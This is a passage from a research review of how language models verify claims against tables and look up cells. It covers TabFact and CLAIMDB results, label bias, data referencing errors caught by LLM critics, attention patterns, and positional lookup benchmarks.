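| Qwen2.5-7B | Yang, Chen and colleagues | 72.2% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Pan and colleagues | 83.4% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yang, Chen and colleagues | 86.5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yang, Chen and colleagues | 90.8% | 82% |
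| DeepSeek-V3 | Yang, Chen and colleagues | 92.4% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | Pan and colleagues | 94.7% | 89% |

GPT-5 mini, the newest model here, scored above the human score. None of these papers tested a frontier model from 2026. Small differences between papers mean little because prompts vary. For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 90.3% in one paper, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.6% in the other.

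Pan and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, has the model write an opposing version of each statement, check both versions against the table and weigh the evidence for each. This raised Llama 3.3's score from 83.4% to 94.1%, and GPT-5 mini scored 96.7% with a variant of the method. They also report how often at least one of Llama's lines of reasoning reached the right verdict: 96.1% of the time with two lines (one opposing version) and 96.7% with four (three opposing versions). These figures mean very little on a yes-or-no task, because at least one of two random guesses would be right 75% of the time, and at least one of four would be right 94% of the time.

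Training on table tasks can greatly improve small models' TabFact scores. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Matters for Table LLMs?*, trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on a collection that includes TabFact examples. Mistral rose from 62.3% to 86.8% and OLMo from 38.2% to 83.8%. OLMo's starting score is well below chance, probably because many of its answers were not usable verdicts. After training on a different collection of table tasks, Mistral instead fell to 11.9%.

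### Judging a statement without its table

Withholding the table is the direct way to look for cues in the wording. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on the statements alone, it scored 50.5% on the test set, so the rewriting procedure seems to have avoided such cues. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) calls judging a statement without its evidence "hypothesis bias".

Wang (2026), in *GLEAN*, looked for cues with a much simpler program that used only surface features, such as how many words and numbers the statement shares with the table, the size of the table, and whether the statement contains words like "not", "all" or "most". After training on 10,000 TabFact statements, the program scored 51.7% on another 10,000.

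Other benchmarks have been easier to answer from the claim alone. According to *FEVEROUS* (2021), a model that saw only the claims in FEVER, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia text, scored about 62%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 33%. On FEVEROUS, which uses both text and tables, the figures were 58% and 56%.

Large language models may also be able to answer without the table by recalling facts from Wikipedia text in their training data. BERT's failure doesn't rule that out. The closest test is in *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* (2024), which removed the tables from 500 two-choice questions, many of them about Wikipedia tables. Without the tables, all the models it tested did little better than guessing. That is reassuring, but the questions were not TabFact statements and the models are now old.

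### Favoring one answer

A model that uses no cues can still lean toward one verdict. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 8,609 complex TabFact statements, split almost evenly between true and false.

| Prompt | True statements judged correctly | False statements judged correctly | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 90% | 38% | 64.1% |
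| Answer directly, with an automatically improved prompt | 68% | 67% | 67.6% |
| Reason in writing first | 85% | 84% | 84.5% |

When it answered directly, Qwen3-32B accepted most of the false statements. It answered "supports" 73% of the time and was right in only 61% of those cases, while its "refutes" answers were right 84% of the time. With an improved prompt, which included an instruction to check the order of items in a claim, the model's preference for "supports" almost disappeared. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change, because it rose by only 3.5 points.

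The guessing formula can account for this kind of bias. Suppose the model can judge a share k of both true and false statements correctly without guessing, and answers "supports" for a share s of the rest. It then scores k + (1 − k)s on true statements and k + (1 − k)(1 − s) on false ones, and the two scores add up to 1 + k. The direct answers scored 0.90 on true statements and 0.38 on false ones, so k = 0.90 + 0.38 − 1 = 0.28. By this estimate, Qwen3-32B could judge about 28% of the statements without guessing, and it answered "supports" for about 86% of the rest. The calculation ignores the 4% of statements for which the model chose "not enough info", which the prompt allowed but which is never right on TabFact. With written reasoning, k rises to 0.69.

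Reasoning helped other models too. Gemma 3 27B rose from 58.6% to 78.3%. On a sample of 400 statements, GPT-4o rose from 73.2% to 87.8%, or to 90.0% when it could also run SQL on the table.

### Changing the numbers in a statement

A model that compares a statement with the table should change its verdict when a number in the statement becomes wrong, and keep it when the number is only written differently. Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tested this with statements from TabFact and four other datasets. Their tests covered eleven kinds of numerical reasoning, including dates, units, rounding, comparison, sorting and arithmetic.

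Some of their edits keep the meaning, such as changing "1.85 meters" to "185 centimeters" or "two" to "2". Others change the meaning so that the label flips. In one edit of this second kind, a program replaces a number with a random one up to 50% higher or lower and also converts it between words and digits. They compared each model's accuracy on the edited statements with its accuracy on the originals. The table shows the results for numbers converted between words and digits. "With examples" means the prompt included two worked examples.

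| Model | Change in accuracy, same meaning | Change in accuracy, label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | −0.3% | −38.9% |
| DeBERTa | −1.8% | +4.1% |
| PaLM 2, with examples | −1.4% | −37.3% |
| Flan-T5, with examples | +1.3% | −78.4% |
| Flan-T5, without examples | −8.8% | +33.4% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | −0.5% | −37.8% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | +5.7% | +44.7% |

These appear to be relative changes, since some of the paper's other figures exceed 100%. A 38% drop would then take a model from 80% accuracy to about 50%.

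Label bias explains the pattern better than an inability to read numbers. A random change of number easily makes a true statement false but seldom makes a false one true, so most of the flipped statements must be false. A model that tends to answer "false" will therefore do much better on them than one that tends to answer "true". GPT-3.5 got much worse with two examples in the prompt and much better without them. The examples could easily have changed which answer it preferred, but they are unlikely to have damaged its ability to read numbers that badly. Akhtar and colleagues also suspect a bias toward one label, along with reliance on accidental patterns in the data. All ten of their models are from 2023 or earlier, and none of the 2025 and 2026 papers above repeated the test on newer ones.

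### A third answer, and evidence too large to read

Later benchmarks made guessing harder and the evidence more realistic. *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (2021) used tables from scientific articles and added a separate task of finding the relevant cells, on which scores were low. *SCITAB* (2023) took claims from computer science papers and added the label "not enough information". With three equally likely labels, random guessing scores 33%, and the formula becomes k = (3 × accuracy − 1) / 2. GPT-4o with written reasoning scored 69.2% on SCITAB in Du and colleagues' tests, which gives a k of 54%. Its 87.8% on TabFact gives a k of 76%. Some of the gap comes from vague claims, such as one method beating another by "a large margin".

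All these tables fit in a prompt. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, January 2026) contains 53,368 claims about 80 databases from BIRD, which average 11.6 tables and 4.6 million records. A model can't read that much data, so it has to check each claim by running queries.

The claims come from about 6,500 BIRD questions, selected because their reference queries draw on a lot of data, for example by sorting, averaging or joining at least three tables. GPT-5 turned each question and its answer into true and false claims. For a question about which California cities have the lowest school enrollment, a true claim lists the right five cities and a false one names others.

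There are three kinds of claims labeled "not enough information." Some concern things the database doesn't record, such as how many families in a town homeschool their children. Others are hypothetical, such as what would have happened if a town had opened a new school. The rest are matters of opinion, such as which town has the most nurturing schools. Three smaller models from other companies reviewed every claim, and any claim that even one of them rejected was removed. This eliminated about 14% of the claims. Any mistakes in BIRD's reference queries carry over into the claims, so Theologitis and colleagues drew the test claims from a part of BIRD that other researchers had cleaned up.

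The study tested 30 models on about 1,000 claims, with equal numbers for each label. Each model could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. Seventeen of the 30 scored below 55%. The table gives overall accuracy and the share of each kind of claim that the model labeled correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75% | 95% | 78% |
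| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 80% | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 80% | 93% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 67% | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 58% | 66% | 11% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 36.6% | 6% | 5% | 98% |

GPT-5 mini's 82.7% corresponds to a k of 74%. The model belongs to the same family as the one that wrote the claims, which may help it a little. The commercial models in the study are mostly the smaller, cheaper versions, and the open ones have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest models can do. Even the smaller models are costly to run on data of this size. Checking the 1,000 claims with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $43.

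The smallest Qwen3 model answered "not enough information" to nearly every claim and still scored above chance. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite bias. They almost never gave that answer when the data was enough to judge the claim, but they often gave a definite verdict when it wasn't. They were especially prone to rejecting claims, and GPT-5 mini's "contradicted" answers were wrong 29% of the time.

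## Why do models take a value from the wrong row or column?

Data referencing errors, in which a model cites a table value wrongly or leaves out one it needs, can occur even when the final answer is right, so Yang and colleagues also checked models' written working. On WikiTableQuestions, they found these errors in 6% to 46% of responses, depending on the model. The errors cause some of the wrong answers, but fewer than the raw counts suggest. Research on models' internals links at least some errors to attention to the wrong cells.

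### A judge that knows the answer

Models can easily take a value from the wrong row or column because many cells in a table look alike. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a table of prizes has one column for the organization and another for the award. The model gave the organization, "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", instead of the award, "Best Supporting Actress". In another example, the model worked through a table row by row and skipped only the row for October 23.

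Thousands of long responses were too many to check by hand, so the study used another language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as the judge. The study split each response wherever the model being tested wrote "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to recheck their work, and Sonnet judged one piece at a time. Sonnet was told to look for incorrect citations and omissions, and to ignore mistakes in calculation or logic.

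Sonnet, which judged the responses, was also given the reference answer because it accepted wrong answers too easily without it. For one question, the model had to name the country with the most silver medals. The Soviet Union had 7 golds and 3 silvers, but the model mistook the 7 for silvers and answered the Soviet Union. Sonnet accepted every figure in that response until it was given the reference answer, when it rechecked the table and found that the 7 was in the Gold column and that Sweden had the most silvers, with 4.

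Three PhD-level annotators then checked 100 of Sonnet's judgments and found 92.67% of them correct on average. That is accurate enough to compare models whose error rates are far apart, but a judge that is wrong about 7% of the time can't measure a rate of 6% very precisely.

Yang and colleagues report three measures. If a "faulty" response is one with at least one data referencing error, the measures are:

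```
error rate        = faulty responses / all responses
correct-in-faulty = faulty responses with the right answer / faulty responses
faulty-in-wrong   = faulty responses with a wrong answer / all wrong answers
```

### Nine models on the same questions

These are the results on WikiTableQuestions, with the tables in JSON. Each model ran at its recommended settings, with temperatures from 0.6 to 1.

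| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Correct-in-faulty | Faulty-in-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.38% | 5.71% | 38.31% | 16.29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.14% | 14.04% | 46.89% | 32.63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.69% | 16.18% | 46.66% | 35.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.32% | 17.56% | 23.85% | 23.60% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.10% | 19.29% | 35.08% | 52.41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.76% | 35.52% | 32.99% | 56.35% |
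| Distill-Llama-8B | 59.78% | 37.96% | 35.96% | 60.45% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 46.04% | 26.90% | 66.61% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.71% | 46.48% | 30.66% | 72.77% |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it takes a value from the wrong row or column. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b are about equally accurate, but Qwen3-8B makes these errors in more than twice as many responses. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on table questions. The training raised accuracy from 43% to 76%, but the rate of these errors also rose slightly.

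Larger models in the Qwen3 family make this error less often, but size doesn't explain the differences between families. Llama 4 Scout is one of the larger models tested and has the highest error rate. It doesn't reason at length before answering, and the test used a compressed 4-bit version, which may be less accurate. How much a model writes probably matters too, because the judge can only find errors in what the model writes down. That may be why Qwen2.5-7B has a fairly low error rate despite having the worst accuracy in the table.

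Qwen3-8B's rate also varied with the task and the format. It was 10.55% on TableBench, a set of harder table questions, and 33.57% on FinQA, whose questions are about company financial reports. On ToTTo, where the model describes part of a table in words, it was 18.45%. On WikiTableQuestions, Markdown gave almost the same rate as JSON (14.34%), and CSV gave a somewhat higher one (17.54%).

Asking Qwen3-8B to be careful made little difference. A prompt telling it to use only the table, and not to omit, miscite or invent anything, lowered its error rate from 14.04% to 12.50% and raised its accuracy by less than half a point.

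Rechecking often fails too, because a model tends to rely on what it has already written instead of returning to the table. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It left out one row and got 16 instead of 17. It then went through the list three more times, once renumbering the rows from zero, and left out the same row each time.

The effect on the final answer depends on the task. On SCITAB, where the model judged claims about scientific tables as true or false, 65.57% of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses still reached the right verdict. One response copied a score of 0.714 as 0.704, but this didn't change the verdict because the model was checking whether another method's 0.763 was higher. Some correct verdicts were also lucky guesses, as on TabFact. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports the same problem with other kinds of source text. People checked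 the reasoning of ten models and found steps that departed from the source in responses with a correct final answer.

### Faulty responses and wrong answers

On WikiTableQuestions, 32.63% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers came with a data referencing error, as did nearly three quarters of Llama 4 Scout's. These figures don't show that careful reading would have prevented that many mistakes.

Qwen3-8B makes these errors in 14.04% of all its responses, so 14.04% of its wrong answers would contain one even if the errors had no effect on the final answer. The actual share is 32.63%. For Llama 4 Scout, the errors appear in 46.48% of all responses and 72.77% of wrong answers.

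Responses that contain an error end in a wrong answer more often than those that don't. The published rates imply that, out of 1,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, about 140 contain an error, and 75 of those (53%) end in a wrong answer. Of the other 860, 154 (18%) end in a wrong answer.

Other factors explain some of this gap. A long or confusing table makes a model more likely to misread a cell, but also more likely to misunderstand the question or make a calculation error. A response can also contain a harmless misreading and then go wrong for an unrelated reason. The judging may widen the gap too. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet, the judge, the reference answer to make it check wrong responses more carefully, so it probably missed more errors in the right ones.

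The paper warns that the share of wrong answers containing an error is not the share caused by one. It also cites an earlier analysis of 50 samples from Distill-Llama-8B, which attributed more than 80% of the model's errors to locating or citing values incorrectly. The paper's own figure for that model is 60.45%, which measures only how often such mistakes and wrong answers occur together.

### Removing the errors

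A better test is to remove the errors and see whether accuracy improves. Yang and colleagues did this in two ways, both using Sonnet to flag faulty text. In the first, they sampled eight responses to each question and kept those with the fewest data referencing errors. Average accuracy rose from 55.2% across all responses to 65.9% across those kept for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench, and from 77.6% to 79.7% for Qwen3-8B on WikiTableQuestions. Majority voting also worked better after this filtering.

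Filtering only selects among finished responses, so it may favor those in which the model was more careful in general. The second method, resampling, changes the response while the model is writing it. Whenever the critic flags a piece, the model rewrites it, in up to eight attempts, and continues from the new version, so the error can't spread to later steps. Resampling raised Distill-Qwen-7B's score on TableBench from 54.77% to 66.73%, the largest gain on a full set of questions.

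However, Sonnet had the reference answers in both experiments, which a critic would not have in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues treat this setup as roughly the best that a critic could do. Access to the answers also weakens the case that the errors caused the wrong answers. If Sonnet finds more errors in wrong responses because it has the reference answers, then rejecting text with errors will raise accuracy somewhat even if the errors are harmless.

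They therefore trained a small critic that isn't given the reference answers. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate 2,000 of Sonnet's judgments. It then judged 5,712 more examples and received a reward when its verdict matched the label. All the examples came from Qwen3-8B's responses to WikiTableQuestions.

The critic was tested on 3,600 pieces of text, half of them faulty, from three models and three sets of questions. Training raised its F1 score from 69.5% to 78.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged pieces that really are faulty and the share of faulty pieces that the critic flags. These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every piece would score 66.7% on this test, only 2.8 points below the untrained critic.

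Artificial errors were a poor substitute for real ones in training the critic. Another version was trained on responses and tables that a program had altered, for example by swapping values between rows or deleting a row. Its performance improved on material like its training data but fell on FinQA and on Llama 4 Scout's responses.

This table compares resampling with the two critics. The gains are in percentage points, on the full sets of questions.

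| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Gain with Sonnet | Gain with small critic | Error rate before and after small critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 77.14% | 1.80 | 1.11 | 14.04% → 10.08% |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 77.48% | 1.83 | 1.02 | 10.55% → 9.33% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.21% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 33.57% → 31.21% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTableQuestions | 49.47% | 6.52 | 4.54 | 46.04% → 30.59% |
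| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.77% | 11.96 | 6.89 | 46.86% → 32.45% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, FinQA | 46.90% | 2.62 | 3.14 | 43.94% → 34.52% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 55.71% | 6.21 | 2.74 | 46.48% → 36.90% |
| Llama 4 Scout, TableBench | 54.56% | 2.64 | 1.83 | 38.54% → 33.87% |
| Llama 4 Scout, FinQA | 58.94% | 0.78 | 0.52 | 30.69% → 28.68% |

Accuracy rose in every row, even without the reference answers, so data referencing errors do cause some wrong answers. The last two columns give a rough estimate of how many. For each point the small critic took off the error rate on WikiTableQuestions, accuracy rose by 0.28 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.29 for the other two models. This suggests that about three in ten faulty responses would have been correct without the error. That is well below the share of faulty responses that gave a wrong answer, which was 53% for Qwen3-8B and 69% for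 Llama 4 Scout.

The estimate is rough because a new attempt can change more than the misread value. On the other two sets, the ratio ranges from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is lowest for Qwen3-8B on FinQA, where a third of the responses are faulty but even Sonnet's help added less than half a point.

Resampling doesn't change the model, yet the model often reads the table correctly on another attempt. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors are avoidable slips, not signs of missing knowledge or ability. But avoiding them is still difficult, and almost a third of Distill-Qwen-7B's responses on WikiTableQuestions remained faulty after resampling with the small critic.

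### How a model settles on a cell

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. In each layer, every token takes in information from the tokens before it. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much it takes from each one.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, followed these weights in 16 models as they answered 2,000 questions, a quarter of them from TabFact. To measure how widely a layer spreads its attention over the table, they used entropy:

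```
H = - Σ p × log(p)
```

Here p is the share of the table's attention that goes to one token, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the table. Suppose each of the 35 entries in the cyclist table is a single token. If attention is spread evenly over them, the entropy is log 35, or about 3.6. If it is split equally between "Garnier" and "Corvo", the entropy is log 2, or about 0.7.

Researchers found that a model's attention to a table goes through three phases. In the first, the early layers spread attention over the whole table. In the second, the middle layers focus on a few cells, and the entropy of attention falls to its lowest point. For a question about which nation won the most gold medals, layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B concentrated on the "China" cell and the "Gold" header, the two cells needed to answer it.

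In the late layers, attention spreads out again, but the table has more influence on the output. Attention weights alone don't show this, because a token can receive a lot of attention and pass on very little, as happens with the general instructions at the start of the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much each part of the prompt adds to the model's internal state, and found that the table's contribution grows with depth and peaks near the final layer. They describe the late layers as amplifying what the middle layers have found.

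The attention patterns in *NeedleInATable* suggest how a model finds a cell by name. Some attention goes to cells in the same row, especially the first one, and some goes to cells in the same column, which is every fifth entry in the cyclist table. A model can then find Garnier's team where that row and column meet.

This may also explain a common mistake. If attention follows the right column but stops at the wrong row, the model will return a plausible value that belongs to something else. Ahsan and colleagues report that many lookup errors in their tests, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, were of this kind, though they don't say how many.

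### Blocking the model's view of the table

To test whether the phases matter, Wang and colleagues set all attention to the table to zero in one quarter of the layers at a time. They tested five models on three benchmarks, with the tables in both Markdown and HTML. Blocking attention to the table in either the first or the second quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points.

The effect of blocking the last quarter of layers depended on the model family. Blocking the first quarter lowered the accuracy of TAMA, a Llama model with extra training on tables, by 58.8 points. Blocking the second lowered it by 56.3, but blocking the last lowered it by only 6.5, so the model had evidently already extracted the necessary information from the table by then. The two Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter was blocked, so their late layers still depend on reading the table.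 The idea that late layers only amplify information from earlier layers therefore fits the Llama models better.

This experiment blocked the whole table, so it shows when a model needs the table but not whether attention to one particular cell determines the answer. To examine this, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15 for each of 200 lookup questions. When those cells included the correct one, Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.2%. When the models answered wrongly, the correct cell was missing from the list in 52.8% of cases for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen.

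Counting right and wrong answers together, the list missed the cell that Llama gave as its answer in 47.0% of cases. If the list missed the correct cell about as often, then the 52.8% among wrong answers is hardly more than usual. The difference is larger for Qwen, at 74.4% among wrong answers compared with 56.1% overall. Missed cells therefore look like a fairly good warning sign of a wrong answer for Qwen and a weak one for Llama. A list of twenty cells is also generous for a small table, since it would cover more than half of the cyclist table.

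Other evidence links attention to misreading. *From Table to Cell* (2026) compared models' attention with 1,600 human-verified maps of the cells relevant to a question. The attention of models that read from left to right, such as Qwen3-8B, matched the maps poorly. LLaDA-8B, in which every token can attend to both earlier and later ones, matched them better and was less sensitive to row order. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues increased a model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value, which reduced later errors. They didn't repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

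Written reasoning may help partly by directing more attention to the table. Wang and colleagues found that models attended to the table more, mainly in the middle and late layers, when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 70% to 82% for a version trained on table questions.

### Larger and newer models

All of this detailed evidence comes from small and mid-sized models. The largest that Wang and colleagues examined has 32 billion parameters, and the newest that Yang and colleagues examined is gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. Nobody appears to have published an error rate like theirs for a frontier model, and outside researchers can't examine the attention of models whose weights are private.

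Older tests show that large models often failed at simple lookups in 2025. In *NeedleInATable*, models had to find a cell from a description in words. DeepSeek-R1 returned the right cell 81% of the time and GPT-4o 68%, barely more than the 66% of Llama 3.1 8B. *MMTU* (2025) found that that year's frontier models still struggled to retrieve a single planted fact from tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns.

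The closest recent evidence comes from a test using pictures of tables. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on 3,000 difficult questions, showing each table in several visual styles. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% when it answered directly and 95.6% when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, rose from 51.4% to 96.2%. Most of the failures without reasoning therefore came from doing several steps at once, not from an inability to see the table.

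They also sorted 100 errors from these two models by hand. They attributed 32% to spatial alignment, meaning that the model lost track of which cell belonged where, and only 4% to misread text alone. If the same share applied to all of GPT-5.4's errors, alignment errors would make up about 9% of its direct answers and 1.4% of its answers with reasoning. But the category is loose. In their example, GPT-5.4 found the right row but read 11.8 as 15.8, and so chose the wrong group. The study also doesn't cover GPT-5.4's successors.

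*MERIT* (2026) found fewer errors of this kind, also on pictures of tables. It used a language model to assign one main cause to each wrong answer in a sample of 1,495 questions. Before extra training, the model it tested took a value from the wrong row, column or header 27 times, or in under 2% of its answers. It reasoned wrongly from correctly read values 199 times. This method would give a lower rate of misreadings than Yang and colleagues' even for the same model, because it counts a misreading only when it was the main cause of a wrong answer.

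## Why is it harder to find where a value sits?

Models find a cell much more reliably from a description in words than from its row and column numbers. In *NeedleInATable*, GPT-4o returned the right cell 68% of the time when the question described it in words, but only 26% of the time when the question gave its row and column numbers. Models have trouble both reading the value at a numbered position and reporting the position of a value.

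### Three kinds of lookup

Researchers often use the word "lookup" for three different tasks. On the cyclist table, counting rows from 1 and leaving out the header, they look like this:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| From a row's name to a value (lookup) | Which team did Lambert ride for? | Borea |
| From a value to its row or column (reverse lookup) | Which column contains "Belgium"? | Country |
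| Between values and numbered positions | What is in row 6, column 3? | Borea |
| | Where is "Belgium"? | Row 3, column 2 |

For the question about Lambert, a model can match "Lambert" and "Team" to the same words in the table. To find row 6, column 3, it has to count lines and separators, because the Markdown text doesn't number the rows or columns. "Where is 'Belgium'?" is also a reverse lookup, but its answer is a row number and a column number, which the text doesn't contain.

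Reading the value at a numbered position always has one right answer, but a reverse lookup can have several when a value repeats, as "Borea" does in rows 2 and 6. A benchmark therefore needs a rule for which answers to accept. *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (Singha, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) accepts any row or column that contains the value, while *Table Meets LLM* (Sui, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) requires all the positions. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by using tables in which no value repeats.

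### The same tables, by words and by number

*NeedleInATable* has 750 tables and about 287,000 questions, split almost evenly between two kinds. For one kind, a program put row and column numbers into a fixed template. For the other, GPT-4o wrote questions in words, such as "What is the result on 20 August 1960". Every model was prompted to think step by step.

| Model | Cell given by number | Cell described in words |
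|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.4% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 35.4% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9% | 81.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors the questions in words, because the researchers filtered those but not the numbered ones. GPT-4o answered each question in words several times, and the researchers dropped any whose agreed answer was not the intended cell. This filtering can hardly explain a gap as wide as Llama's, though. GPT-4o's own 68% also looks odd, since its agreed answer to every remaining question had been correct. Some of its misses probably come from differences between runs or from how it wrote its answers.

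Tables with merged cells and several levels of headers lower all the scores for finding cells by number. In HTML, no model found more than 10% of these tables' cells that way. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% by number on such tables in Markdown and 10% in HTML, yet it correctly answered 85% of the questions asked in words about the HTML versions. In HTML, a merged cell appears once, with the number of columns it covers, so the models' column counts may have differed from those used for the reference answers. Without this group of tables, DeepSeek-R1's average by number rises to 78%, close to its score in words.

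Models are worse at finding a cell by its numbered position when the table is larger. Researchers cropped Markdown tables to squares and asked models for cells by number. As the tables grew from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells, accuracy fell from 50% to 17% for GPT-4o, from 26% to 3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 73% to 51% for DeepSeek-R1. Models did best on the first and last rows. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on code beat GPT-4o at six of the seven table sizes, perhaps because code, like Markdown tables, relies on separators.

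These results fit the idea that a model has to count to find a position. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, was only slightly better than Qwen2.5-14B on questions in words, but almost three times as good on questions by number. Long reasoning lets a model count in writing. In *MMTU*, frontier chat and reasoning models from 2025 scored between 52% and 94% on locating cells by row and column, so some had largely solved the task.

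### A benchmark that swaps the names

Sui and colleagues published an influential early benchmark that uses the two names the other way round. Their "cell lookup" gives a value and asks for its position, which is a reverse lookup. Their "reverse lookup" gives a position and asks for the value there. The benchmark has seven tasks, each tested on 1,500 Wikipedia tables. These are the scores with tables in HTML:

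| What the model has to give | Name in the benchmark | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first and last cells of the table | Table partition | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| The row and column numbers of a value | Cell lookup | 44.0% | 73.3% |
| The value at given row and column numbers | Reverse lookup | 47.3% | 59.5% |
| The name of a column, given its number | Column retrieval | 63.3% | 69.3% |
| All the values in a row, given its number | Row retrieval | 42.0% | 50.2% |
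| The number of rows and columns | Size detection | 67.0% | 83.4% |
| The number of any column with merged cells | Merged cell detection | 76.7% | 81.3% |

Finding a value's position is not always harder than reading the value at a given position. GPT-3.5 was slightly worse at finding positions than at reading values. GPT-4 scored 14 points higher on finding positions than on reading values, though it was tested on only 300 questions per task.

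The scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary set of questions. Before the test, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question several times at temperature 0.7 and removed every question it always got right. It would almost certainly have got those questions right in the test itself, which they ran at temperature 0.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose GPT-3.5 always answers 400 out of 1,000 questions correctly and gets 44% of the other 600 right. It would score 66% on the full set but 44% after the filter removes those 400. If GPT-4 gets the same 400 right and 73% of the rest, it falls from 84% to 73%. The filter widens the gap between the models from 17 points to 29. It also makes tasks look more alike in difficulty, because it removes more questions from the easier tasks.

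The prompt also affected the results. It normally included one worked example, which showed, among other things, whether numbering starts at zero or one. Without the example, GPT-3.5's score for finding a position fell from 44% to 9%. Removing the markers that separate the table from the rest of the prompt raised the score from 44% to 59%.

Other early tests also found low scores. *Table-GPT* (2023) gave GPT-3 a value that occurred only once in a table and asked for the name of its column. GPT-3 answered correctly for 46% of 1,000 real tables. *Uncovering Limitations of Large Language Models in Information Seeking from Tables* used two-option questions, such as what row 3 contains, and most of the 12 models tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

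In 2026, Ahsan and colleagues adapted the tasks of Sui and colleagues for newer models. With HTML tables, Gemma 3 27B gave the right position for a value 23% of the time and the right value for a position 33% of the time. InternVL3.5-14B scored 16% on both. Both models were much better with columns than with rows. Given a column's number, Gemma answered correctly 71% of the time, but given a row's number, it listed the row's values correctly only 11% of the time. The column names are together at the top of the table, whereas a model has to pass every earlier cell to reach a row. The row task is also stricter, because one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Both models are mid-sized and well behind the best current models.

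### StructQA and shuffled tables

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, argue that models fail at these tasks because serialization loses the table's structure. Their benchmark, StructQA, takes 500 tables from WikiTableQuestions and asks 15 questions about each, for 7,500 in total. There are five tasks:

- Give the value in a named column of a numbered row.
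- Name the columns in which a numbered row contains a given value.
- Find the rows in which a named column contains a given value.
- List the distinct values in a named column.
- List the values in a numbered row.

Averaged over the five tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 41.9%, GPT-4 51.4%, DeepSeek-R1 57.5% and GPT-4.1 60.3%. These averages don't show whether finding a row is harder than reading a cell.

The benchmark also repeats each question after shuffling the table's rows and columns. Li and colleagues reason that order carries no meaning in most tables, so a model that understands the structure should give the same answer. They call the share of unchanged answers robustness. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and a Llama model trained on tables all scored below 40%.

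A model can have high robustness because it repeats the same wrong answer. TAPAS, an older model built for tables, often did this, and had a robustness of 65% but an accuracy of under 5%. Shuffling the rows can also change the right answer to a question that refers to a row by number, unless every row keeps its old number as a label. In the cyclist table, row 4 is Garnier's, but after shuffling it may be Rossi's.

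### What serialization does to position

Serializing a table as text separates some related cells, and the order in which the cells are written determines which ones. A program can still rebuild the grid from the separators in Markdown or the tags in HTML.

Ma and colleagues tested this by writing the same 256-cell tables both row by row and column by column. The tables ranged from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns, with 300 tables of each shape. Each question identified a row by its value in one named column and asked for its value in another. In the column-by-column text, each header came directly before its values.

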